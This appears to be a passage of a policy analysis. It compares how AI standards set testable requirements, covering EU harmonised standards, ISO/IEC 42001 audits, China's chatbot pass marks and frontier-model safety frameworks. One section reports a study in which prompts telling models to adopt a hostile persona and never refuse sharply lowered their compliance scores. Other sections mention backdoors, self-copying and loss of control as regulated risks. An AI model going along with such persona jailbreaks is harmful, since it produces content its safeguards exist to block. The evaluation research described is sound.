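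Sector standards cost money to write and maintain. If a sector standard saves 20,000 per assessment, as in the ladder example, and its upkeep costs 500,000 a year, it needs 25 assessments a year to cover its upkeep. Skin cancer software might reach that number, but many narrower uses won't. Maintaining thirty such standards would cost 15 million a year. These figures leave out the melanomas that a better test would catch, and catching them may be the best reason to write a standard for skin cancer first.

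Experts' time may be scarcer than money. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call from an EU-funded standards project, asked specialists to join the committee's work on both topics. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the committee's draft on quality management drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough votes in its first ballot. At 15 minutes each, the comments alone would take one person eight weeks for a single general standard.

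The repository is meant to keep test methods current, and it would have to be updated quickly, since Tamponi and colleagues note that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. They describe its closest precedent, the OECD's catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI, as out of date. A European repository would need paid staff who test the methods and delete bad ones, because providers have a reason to recommend tests that their own products pass.

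The repository's legal position would also be awkward. A provider would gain a presumption of conformity by following an older test in a cited standard, but not by using the repository's newest test. The committee could have the standard refer to the latest version of the repository, but the Commission would then be giving legal effect to tests it had never checked.

Some of this would be easier if the committee separated out the parts that go out of date quickly. Melanomas will look much the same in ten years, so a minimum number of cases and a recall threshold can stay in a standard for a long time. Phone cameras and methods of attack change every year, so those parts belong in the repository. A public body could also keep a set of test photographs secret and replace part of it each year, so that providers couldn't train on it.

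### What became of prEN 18229-2

For some time, prEN 18229-2, the second part of a framework for trustworthy AI, was meant to contain the EU's accuracy and robustness requirements. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an early entry in the German standards body's register, described it as containing high-level horizontal requirements and a method to "contextualize" them to particular fields or applications. That would have been a modest version of what Tamponi and colleagues want. In February 2026, ETUC reported that the working group was about to send its final version to the Commission, ahead of the public enquiry.

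By July, the number 18229-2 referred to a different standard. A data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), lists Part 1 as logging, Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight. Its list of major projects includes no part on accuracy or robustness. The committee had evidently split the old Part 1, which covered all three subjects, and reused the number 18229-2. Accuracy and robustness became separate projects, Parts 4 and 5, which DIN dates to 4 August 2026.

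The change has caused some confusion. DIN lists a draft of Part 2 under the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but the summary describes requirements for transparency. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, publishes a non-binding robustness guide for providers to use until the standards are available, and the guide refers them to prEN 18229-2 for accuracy and robustness.

StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the new accuracy part as "not specific to any particular sector", and the summary no longer mentions a method for adapting the requirements to particular fields, though the finished text may still include one. Other documents will cover some types of system. Luxembourg's list includes a draft on evaluating computer vision, which could help the maker of a mole program calculate recall from photographs but is unlikely to specify how many melanomas the program may miss.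 Tamponi and colleagues had hoped that the third part of an international series on neural networks would provide robustness tests and metrics. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, gives a methodology for using statistical methods, but it doesn't refer to a field of use either.

The accuracy project began 16 months before Article 15 starts to apply to the uses in Annex III, and just under two years before it applies to medical devices. The working group can presumably reuse much of the text it finished in February, but Part 4 still has to go through a public enquiry and the Commission's assessment.

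## Certifying the organisation instead of the AI system

The EU has no finished standard for how accurate an AI mole detector must be, but the company that makes one can already get a certificate for how it manages AI. These certificates are based on management system standards, which require an organisation to set aims, assign duties, keep records and correct faults. ISO 9001 covers quality and ISO 14001 covers the environment. ISO/IEC 42001, the international management system standard for AI, appeared in December 2023. It shares its clause numbers and much of its wording with the others, so a company that already follows ISO 9001 has done part of the work needed to meet it.

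Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply ISO/IEC 42001. Top managers have to adopt an AI policy. The organisation has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their impact on people, audit itself, and remove the causes of any faults it finds. An annex lists controls, meaning measures that change a risk. According to Standards Australia's *Spotlight on AS ISO/IEC 42001*, the controls cover subjects such as data quality, logs and human oversight. The organisation doesn't have to adopt all of them. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion or exclusion.

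### An audit of one clause

Clause 6.1.1 requires the organisation to "establish and maintain AI risk criteria" that help it distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks, and to keep records of what it did about the risks it found. Suppose an auditor visits a company that allows its screening software to wrongly reject up to 8 per cent of qualified job applicants.

Elevate Consult's *Final Audit Evidence Collection for ISO 42001 AIMS* describes the two stages of the audit. In stage 1 the auditor reads the documents and checks the design of the management system. In stage 2 the auditor checks whether people work that way. ISO 42001 Consultant, a website for companies preparing for an audit, similarly distinguishes documents, such as a policy, from records, such as minutes, which show that somebody followed the policy. A company that lacks either has a nonconformity, meaning an unfulfilled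 requirement.

| The auditor asks | Good evidence | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| What are your criteria for acceptable risk? | A dated document that sets the 8 per cent limit and names the manager who approved it | Nobody wrote any criteria down, or the text says only that risks must be "reasonable" |
| Which systems do they cover? | A list of the company's AI systems and the intended use of each | The list omits a tool that the company launched in spring |
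| How did you apply them to the June release? | A test report showing 6.5 per cent, and a signed comparison with the limit | The test report exists, but nobody compared it with the limit |
| What did you do when a release exceeded the limit? | A decision to hold back the March release at 9 per cent, and the result of a second test | The company sold it anyway and kept no record of why |
| Who keeps the criteria up to date? | Minutes of a yearly review | The only version dates from the week before the audit |

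Competent auditors would mostly agree on these verdicts. Applying "reasonable" in the first row takes some judgement, because the clause only requires the criteria to "support" the distinction between acceptable and unacceptable risks.

As under the EU's draft standard on risk management, the company cannot fail the audit merely because its limit seems too high. The auditor can ask whether the company considered the people it wrongly rejects, since clause 4.2 requires it to identify interested parties and their requirements. But the same clause lets the company decide which of those requirements its management system will address. An auditor could object if the limit broke a law, because the AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, but this helps only where the law is specific enough for a limit to break it.

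Auditors also read only a sample of the records. If the company made 40 releases and compared 36 of them with its limit, an auditor who picks five at random has a 57 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. If the auditor does find a missing comparison, the company has to remove its cause, for example by blocking any release that has no test result. Under the general rules for certifiers, the company must correct a serious nonconformity before it receives the certificate, but for a minor one it only needs a correction plan that the certifier accepts.

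Clause 6.1.1 is therefore both testable and general. An auditor can look for dated criteria and signed comparisons at a bank, a hospital or a chatbot company. The clause fits all of them because each organisation sets its own criteria, so a buyer can learn little from the certificate about how any one system behaves.

In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 50 manage AI well and 50 badly, and 5 per cent of the first group and 15 per cent of the second release a dangerous system. If the audit passes all 50 well-managed companies and 20 of the others, about 8 per cent of the certified companies release a dangerous system, compared with 10 per cent of all companies. If consultants then teach the badly managed companies what to file, so that 45 of them pass, the rate among certified companies rises to almost 10 per cent, and a buyer learns almost nothing from the certificate.

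### Rules for the certifiers

A certifier earns its fees from the companies it judges, and it could attract more of them with short audits and undemanding auditors. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), partly guards against this. It adds requirements for AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. It covers conflicts of interest, the competence of auditors, the contents of certificates, complaints, and surveillance after certification. A binding annex deals with calculating audit time, and another annex gives worked examples. BSI, the British standards body, says the competence criteria are specific because the market is new.

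The certifier also has to check the scope of the certificate. According to *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025), the British certifier ISOQAR's advice to clients, the audit programme must identify whether the client provides, develops or uses AI. The certifier must make sure the client's risk assessment reflects its activities and extends to the boundaries stated in the scope.

Those boundaries can be narrow. One of ISOQAR's sample scopes covers a platform that checks sales and marketing data, "used exclusively" by certain managers in the sales and marketing teams. A company could hold that certificate and also sell screening software that no auditor has looked at. The certificate would state its scope accurately, but a buyer would have to read it to learn that the screening software isn't covered. ISO/IEC 42006 has a clause on the use of marks and a template for the certificate, which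 should help buyers who ask to see the certificate.

IEC says the standard aims to "support the demonstration of competence, consistency and reliability" by certifiers. Accreditation bodies could measure consistency directly by sending two certifiers to the same company and comparing their findings, as Brajnik and colleagues did with web pages.

### EN 18286 and the AI Act

EN 18286:2026, the only standard the Commission has cited for the AI Act, also covers the organisation, but for a different purpose. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Since the Commission cited it in October, providers who apply it are presumed to conform with Article 17 on quality management, as Arthur Cox confirms.

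The October 2025 draft in the catalogue of iTeh Standards shows how far its starting point is from that of ISO/IEC 42001.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 (October 2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Organisations that provide AI systems, mainly high-risk ones |
| Purpose | Responsible AI in pursuit of the organisation's own objectives | Compliance with the AI Act |
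| Meaning of risk | The "effect of uncertainty", good or bad | The probability of harm combined with its severity |
| Controls | The organisation selects them and justifies its selection | The provider plans how to meet each legal requirement that applies |
| Benefit under the AI Act | None | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 |

Under ISO/IEC 42001's definition, the risk from wrongly rejecting 8 per cent of qualified applicants includes the possibility that the company may lose customers or be sued. Under the draft of EN 18286, risk means harm, including interference with the applicants' fundamental rights. JRC researchers wrote in 2024 that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations, whereas the Act protects individuals. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives this mismatch in goals and definitions as the reason for requesting a new standard.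 The gap is smaller in practice than the definitions suggest, because ISO/IEC 42001 separately requires an assessment of each system's impact on individuals and societies.

The existing standards also omit some of Article 17's requirements. In a webinar comparing them, BSI (2026) found nothing in ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 42001 on reporting serious incidents or communicating with the authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 does have controls for data management, but an organisation can leave them out. BSI sells standards and certification, so it benefits if companies think they need another standard, but the gaps are easy to confirm from the standards' contents lists.

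Buyers may confuse the two standards, since CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard in March 2026 and its number now also begins with "EN". It still has no role in showing conformity with the Act. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office indicated as early as May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the final law.

EN 18286 is closer to the law, but an assessor who uses it still mostly checks plans and records. The draft requires a provider to decide how it will meet each essential requirement, such as accuracy, and to document the decision. There are no cited standards or common specifications for those requirements yet, so the provider has to use some other standard or its own solution. An assessor can confirm that the maker of the mole detector documented a method for accuracy, but that method could be "at least 60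 per cent of melanomas". In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer group ANEC welcomes the standard because it translates legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified", and expects stronger safeguards against unsafe AI. Assessors can verify the processes, but the strength of the safeguards will depend on the methods that providers choose.

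The presumption of conformity also does not usually involve an outside auditor, since most providers will assess themselves. A company that follows EN 18286 can therefore get this legal benefit without ever being audited, while the outside audit required for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has no legal effect under Article 17.

### Whether management rules improve outcomes

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) makes the best-known case for process requirements, which in this approach require a firm to plan how it will reduce a harm. It argues that the approach can be effective when firms differ too much for a single technique to suit them all and when the regulator has trouble measuring results.

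American meat inspection is one of their cases. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which reveals very little about bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) required each plant to find the points in its process where it can control a hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it and keep records. A maker of cooked chicken might choose the oven, require every batch to reach 74°C, and recook any that don't. The plant sets the limit itself, much like the company with the screening software. But government inspectors may also take samples, and a plant that ships contaminated meat breaks the rules regardless of its plan.

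Sampling has its own problems. USDA combined the planning rule with pass marks for salmonella, and at Supreme Beef, a Texas producer of ground beef, 47 per cent of the first samples contained the bacteria, against a limit of 7.5 per cent. After further failures USDA moved to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant. A federal appeals court stopped USDA in 2001 because salmonella can arrive in the raw meat, so a failed test did not prove that the plant was insanitary.

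Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, noted that research on these rules had lagged behind their use. One of the strongest studies since then, Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), used data on just over 31,000 American manufacturing plants to examine laws in 14 states that required plants to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Plants under these laws cut their toxic releases by roughly 30 per cent more than other plants did, but the difference faded after about six years. Perhaps plants found the cheap improvements in their early plans and had few left to find later. The comparison is fairly good because plants had to plan by law rather than by their managers' choice. But plants reported their own releases, and the states that passed such laws may have differed from the others in other ways.

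Voluntary certification is harder to study because well-run companies may be the ones that seek certificates. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 large American sources of air pollution and found that those with ISO 14001 certificates reduced their emissions faster, even after adjusting for past emissions and for the choice to seek a certificate. David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) matched Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were more likely to survive and grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. ISO 9001 covers quality rather than safety, so even a small effect on injuries is encouraging, but it gives little reason to rely on such a certificate for safety.

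Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's own programme of management practices, had mixed results in the years before the industry required independent certification. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied some 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001. In one paper, they found that plants whose owners had joined the programme raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 per cent relative to comparable plants. In another, they found that joining reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants a year. One possible explanation is that accidents damage the owner's plant while pollution harms the neighbours, so managers planned better for the harm their own companies would bear. If that is right, an AI company's management system will handle outages better than harm to job applicants who never learn why they were rejected.

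Defenders of process rules usually argue that such rules suit risks a regulator cannot specify in advance. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces in the United States, chose process rules after the 1984 disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. No agency could write safe procedures for every refinery, drug factory and water treatment works. Since 1992, OSHA has required each firm that handles dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong, write its own procedures, and audit its compliance every three years. AI systems seem to fit Coglianese and Lazer's conditions at least as well, since their uses range from marking exams to controlling the power grid and much of the harm is hard to see.

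But a regulator that has trouble measuring results also has trouble telling a good plan from a bad one, and Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that it is unclear what counts as "good management". In March 2005, 13 years after OSHA adopted its rule, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. OSHA then fined BP more than 21 million dollars. Federal investigators found that in the previous ten years OSHA had carried out only nine of its most thorough planned inspections under the rule, none of them at a refinery. The rule was probably sensible, but hardly anyone was checking whether refineries followed it in substance.

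The evidence supports the defence best where harm is also measured. Bennear could measure an effect because American plants have to report their toxic releases every year, and having to publish those figures also gave managers a reason to act on their plans. The nearest equivalent for AI will be the serious-incident reports that the AI Act requires from providers of high-risk systems, starting in December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. If 2 per cent of systems had a serious incident each year and good management halved that, researchers would need about 2,300 systems with certified management and 2,300 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in one year. They may struggle to find enough systems without certified management if most providers adopt EN 18286 for its legal benefit.

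## China's numerical pass marks for generative AI

In China, a company that wants to open a chatbot to the public has to show that at least 90 per cent of the chatbot's answers to a set of test questions are acceptable. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, by contrast, can certify a chatbot company without reading any of its chatbot's answers. The Chinese requirement is closer to the 150 kg ladder clause than anything in the EU's AI Act is.

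### From a general law to a filing

China issued its Interim Measures for generative AI services in July 2023. Many of their requirements are general, such as taking "effective measures" to make content more accurate and reliable. Article 17 requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this applies to nearly every chatbot or image generator open to the public.

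Seven months later, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, supplied criteria for that assessment in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003. A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, followed, taking effect on 1 November 2025. The letters GB/T mark a recommended standard, so it isn't legally binding, but a provider that ignores it will struggle to file.

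*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* gives the best account of the filing procedure. It is by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024. A provider usually registers its algorithm first, which is mostly a formality. To offer a public service, it then submits a report on its own safety tests, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also opens accounts for provincial officials, who question the model before launch or, according to some lawyers, hire agencies to do so. If the officials are dissatisfied, the provider retrains the model and the officials test it again.

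Scholars disagree about whether to call this registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang noted that lawyers see many firms merely registering their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argued that, in practice, regulators withhold acceptance until a model satisfies them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view, at least for large public services. An application that only calls a model someone else has already filed goes through a lighter local registration.

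### The pass marks

Both documents list the same 31 risks and use nearly the same numbers.

| What the provider tests | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Rejects the source if over 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy" | Same |
| Training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 random items, 96% acceptable | Same, for each type of data (text, images, audio, video) |
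| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of all the data, 98% acceptable | Same, for each type of data |
| Bank of questions on the 31 risks | At least 2,000, with monthly updates | Same, covering every language and type of output |
| Answers to at least 1,000 of those questions | 90% acceptable in each of three tests, judged by people, by keywords and by a classification model | 90% acceptable in each of two tests, judged by people and by software |
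| At least 300 questions that the model should refuse, from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused | Same |
| At least 300 questions that the model should answer, from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused | Same |

Using two opposing refusal tests is good design. A chatbot that refused everything would produce almost nothing illegal, just as the mole program that always answers "benign" raises no false alarms, but it would fail the test on questions it should answer, which cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

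The national standard formally demands less than TC260-003, although it looks stricter. TC260-003 required specific sample sizes and pass rates, and only recommended the size of the question banks. The national standard puts the 90 per cent pass rate for answers and the 5 per cent limit for data sources in its main text, and the other figures in the table in an appendix marked "for reference". Read literally, it would let a provider pass by asking ten questions and getting nine acceptable answers. A model that answers only 70 per cent of such questions acceptably would pass that test about 15 per cent of the time. Regulators are unlikely to accept so small a test, but they would have to use their own discretion to reject it.

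The national standard also omits several clauses of TC260-003. Under those clauses, providers were to use only foundation models that had been filed with the authorities, assess the supply chain for their chips, and have at least three responsible people sign an in-house assessment. They were also to watch for AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help make biological or chemical weapons, but TC260-003 included no test for this. The national standard adds checks for backdoors hidden in a model, rules for models that run on a user's phone, and a method and an expected result for nearly every requirement.

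### What 90 per cent allows

A service that answers 1,000 questions passes with up to 100 bad answers. Chance also affects the score, since another random draw of questions would give a slightly different one. If a service gives acceptable answers to a share p of all questions of this kind, the number of acceptable answers in a sample of n questions has a standard deviation of

√(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 9.5

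when p is exactly 90 per cent. Such a service will usually score between 88 and 92 per cent. The chance of passing one test depends on the true share as follows:

| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of scoring at least 90% |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

With a sample of 1,000, luck therefore matters only within about two points of the pass mark. Drawing those questions from a bank of only 2,000 reduces the spread of scores by about 30 per cent, if the aim is to measure performance on that bank. Repeated attempts, which neither document limits, weaken the test more. A service with a true score of 89 per cent that draws new questions each time has about a 52 per cent chance of passing at least once in four tries.

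A bigger weakness is that the 90 per cent pass mark applies to all 31 risks together. The question bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the eight political and public-order risks and nine kinds of discrimination, but only 20 for each of the other 14 risks. These minimums total 1,130 questions, and the provider decides what the other 870 in a bank of 2,000 cover. Seven of the 14 risks concern the rights of other people, including their health, privacy and reputation. A provider that writes only the minimum for these seven has 140 such questions in the bank, or about 70 in a sample of 1,000. Its service could answer all of them badly and still score 93 per cent. The eight political and public-order risks make up at least 200 questions in a typical sample, so a service that answered all of those badly would fail. A separate pass mark for each group of risks would close this gap, though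 the smaller groups would need more questions.

The score also does not measure how often users will see bad answers. Suppose a chatbot answers 10 million questions a day and one in 1,000 touches on a listed risk. If 10 per cent of those 10,000 answers were bad, users would receive 1,000 bad answers a day. The real number could be lower, because the test applies to the model's raw output and providers usually add filters. It could be higher if users ask harder questions than the provider used in the test.

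### Who writes the questions and judges the answers

The provider writes the test questions and must also write the procedure for recognising each of the 31 risks. It then judges the answers using its own employees, keyword lists and classification models. TC260-003 allowed providers to hire an outside agency, but industry insiders said in 2024 that practically nobody had done so, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* by Bit Wise. China fixes the limit for acceptable risk, whereas the EU's draft standard lets providers choose their own.

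Providers can choose questions of very different difficulty. For the risk of sex discrimination, a provider can ask "Should women earn less than men for the same job?", which almost any current model handles well. It can also ask for ten short stories about nurses and engineers and count how many of the engineers are men. Both belong in the question bank, but a service might score 99 per cent on the first kind and 60 per cent on the second. Two providers that both report 93 per cent have used different questions, so their scores don't show which service is safer. The requirement is testable in that a number decides the verdict, but two competent assessors who each wrote their own questions could easily reach different verdicts on the same service.

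The definitions of the risks are also general, and include "harming the national image", "violation of business ethics" and "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". The pass mark only counts judges' verdicts, which can differ. If a user asks about air pollution in Chinese cities and the chatbot gives accurate figures with some criticism of local officials, one judge may see a factual answer and another may see harm to the national image.

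Lawyers also disagree about these verdicts, as evaluators did about web pages. In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three legal experts separately judge the same 249 questions. Their agreement was 0.61 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a similar exercise, a model described in theoretical terms how someone could deliberately start a health crisis to disturb social order, and the expert who reviewed its account could only answer "hard to say".

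With a kappa of 0.61, a service's score can depend heavily on which expert marks the answers. The published accuracy figures imply that about 9 per cent of the 249 answers broke the rules. If the kappa refers to a simple verdict of acceptable or unacceptable, two of the experts would disagree on roughly 6 answers in 100, or 60 in a test of 1,000. In the worst case, the stricter expert rejects all 60 and the more lenient one accepts them, so the same service scores 88 per cent with one and 94 per cent with the other, a wider gap than chance usually produces.

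In the same experiment, a single language model used as a judge caught only 59 per cent of the answers that most of the experts had rejected. Three models that learned from 50 expert corrections and then voted caught 95.5 per cent. The national standard sets no minimum accuracy for the software a provider uses as a judge, though accuracy would be easy to test.

### How 20 models did on the same questions

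Cui and colleagues also gave 20 models the same test. They used 2,100 questions from a public set by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, both of which helped draft the standard, and added 203 of their own on China's constitution. Among the Chinese models, Qwen3 gave acceptable answers 98.0 per cent of the time, Kimi-K2 96.8 per cent and GLM-4.7 91.6 per cent. A small DeepSeek model scored 86.4 per cent, and Yi-34B, which was released before TC260-003, scored 73.2 per cent.

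Five of the 11 foreign models met the threshold, a better result than one might expect. Claude 4.5 scored 98.3 per cent, higher than any Chinese model whose score the paper lists. The Chinese models scored higher on average, mainly on the constitution and "core socialist values", but the gap was small on commercial matters such as trade secrets. Many of the questions evidently cover things that developers everywhere try to prevent. An average over all the risks can hide a difference on political questions, which Chinese officials probably care about most.

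The standard's tests do not include red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), as Bit Wise pointed out about the 2024 draft. The final text mentions questions that can provoke risky output as one possible training aid, but sets no pass mark for them. When Cui and colleagues told the models to adopt a hostile persona and never refuse, the Chinese models' scores fell from 97.0 to 90.6 per cent, which is still a pass, and the foreign models' scores fell from 88.6 to 61.4 per cent.

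### The filing system in practice

By August 2024, 190 services had completed the filing. The total reached 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 it was 1,245, with another 955 applications registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Nobody outside the government knows how many providers gave up, because regulators publish only the successes. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, since a provider can always adjust its model and try again.

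Officials often want more than the written minimum. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of 97 per cent instead of 95. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported in July 2024 that the regulator was asking for 20,000 to 70,000 questions. A provider can meet every published figure and still not know whether it will pass the officials' own tests, because those tests and their pass marks are secret.

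Testing may also be weaker after launch. Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations* quotes a developer in Shanghai as saying that models have to respond during the regulator's tests, but "once they go live, no one pays attention anymore". After launch, some companies blocked all questions about President Xi, which the limit on refusals is meant to discourage. Bit Wise heard that regulators do stay in touch with providers after launch, so practice probably varies. Providers have to repeat their own assessment after "important" updates, a term the standard doesn't define. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian studied more than 6,000 records and found that the registry generally tracks families of models and that new versions mostly don't show up in it. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share one entry.

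In December 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published the results of that year's inspections of filed and registered services. ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026) reports that over 60 per cent of companies had problems with the sources, labelling or use of their training data. The standard requires safety training and examinations for data labellers, but one leading developer had left its labellers' qualifications and training entirely to its suppliers and knew nothing about them. These requirements are testable, since an inspector could have checked the records before the service opened. The ministry described filing as an entry procedure, not proof of safety, and said that most operators concentrate on making models "say fewer wrong things" but lack verifiable control over outputs and data.

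### Content control, clarity and speed

The ministry's complaint resembles that of foreign critics. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the main goal of the 2023 regulation as keeping public AI models from producing content that violates China's controls on information. The standard fits that description, since its refusal tests need to cover only the political, public-order and discrimination risks, and no test measures whether a model can help with a cyberattack or make a weapon. Local penalties in 2025 also mostly concerned content and missing filings, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*.

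*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) takes the numerical thresholds as evidence that regulators are willing to set safety standards based on what AI systems can do. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that officials who already enforce strict content rules could also require tests for dangerous capabilities. Officials clearly have the authority to test models before launch and already do so. But the current thresholds measure what a model writes in response to questions, and a model can refuse all 300 test questions and still have a dangerous capability that a determined user could extract.

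Defenders of the pass marks emphasise their clarity. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, described TC260-003 as a clear standard for the assessment that Article 17 requires. A start-up can read the figures, build the question banks and estimate whether it would pass before it meets an official. China also had its criteria seven months after the law, while European providers are still waiting for most of theirs. Officials in Beijing reported in February that individual guidance for companies had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

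Legal scholars at Tongji University concluded in *Science* that China's approach has encouraged open-source AI while keeping risks under control, according to Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025). Part of their argument is that a developer that only releases a model for others to download does not have to file it. The growth in filings shows that the procedure has not stifled the industry, but it is weak evidence that the test made services safer, because nobody has published how often filed and unfiled services cause harm.

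The monthly updates are one of the standard's better ideas because the questions can change while the pass marks stay the same for years, so the committee doesn't have to revise the text whenever a new risk or political directive appears. In May 2026 *Boiling the Frog* (2026) still named GB/T 45654-2025 as the standard that providers have to satisfy. It also reported that China's standards body is developing a mandatory national standard for AI agents, which would be binding in a way the current one is not. For that standard, the committee will need tests of actions as well as answers, because an agent that deletes the wrong files can still describe what it did in acceptable words.

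## Frontier AI thresholds set by developers and by law

China's regulators set the pass mark for a chatbot but let its provider write the test questions. For the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, the EU, California and New York let the developer choose both the tests and the thresholds. These models can write software, answer medical questions and plan experiments, so legislators cannot classify them by use, as the AI Act does with high-risk systems. The rules mostly require the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. A framework describes the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, how the developer tests for them, and what it does if it finds them. Outsiders can then check, at least in principle, whether the developer followed its framework.

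### What the rules require

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies sign voluntarily, describes one way to comply. The code's safety and security chapter lists four risks that every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

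For each of these risks, the signatory defines tiers of model capability, which must be measurable and include at least one beyond what the model can do now. The signatory tests the model, allows a safety margin for error, and goes ahead with development or release only if it finds the risk acceptable by its own criteria. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

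The Code does not set a numerical limit on how dangerous a model may be. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that signatories still have to fix their criteria in advance, so they cannot loosen them just before a release. They can revise the framework between releases if they record how and why they changed it and send the new version to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, within five business days.

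Other parts of the chapter are much more precise:

| Subject | What an assessor with access can settle | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | The report to the AI Office includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test | The test methods are "at least state-of-the-art" |
| Theft of the model | The company checks at least every six months who has access to the model's parameters | Cybersecurity is "adequate" |
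| Incidents | An initial report arrives within two days if the model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within ten if someone died | The detail is "appropriate for the severity of the incident" |
| Release | The AI Office has the safety report by the launch, or within 15 business days after an interim report | The safety margin is "appropriate" |

The Code requires companies to protect their models against theft by a team comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to 1 million euros on the attack. A company could hire such a team and see whether it succeeds. The Code requires only "frequent" trial attacks "as appropriate", but a regulator could easily turn this description of the attacker into a test.

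The chapter also requires a signatory's tests to be reliable, meaning reproducible, and valid, meaning that their results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Signatories can show this by, for example, using large samples and reporting how far human judges agreed. W3C never required that reporting for its accessibility criteria.

A company that follows the Code gains less than one that follows a harmonised standard, which gives a presumption of conformity. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission had not yet requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models, so their providers had no route to that presumption.

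California has had a similar rule since January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute specifically about frontier AI safety and transparency. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to write, implement and clearly publish a framework explaining how they set and assess their thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The law doesn't set the thresholds itself. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to follow the published framework or making a materially false statement about it.

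The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". An attorney general could have used that general clause to challenge a model even if its developer had followed its own framework. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the clause and brought the Act close to California's law, though New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and California usually gives them 15 days. The Act takes effect in January 2027.

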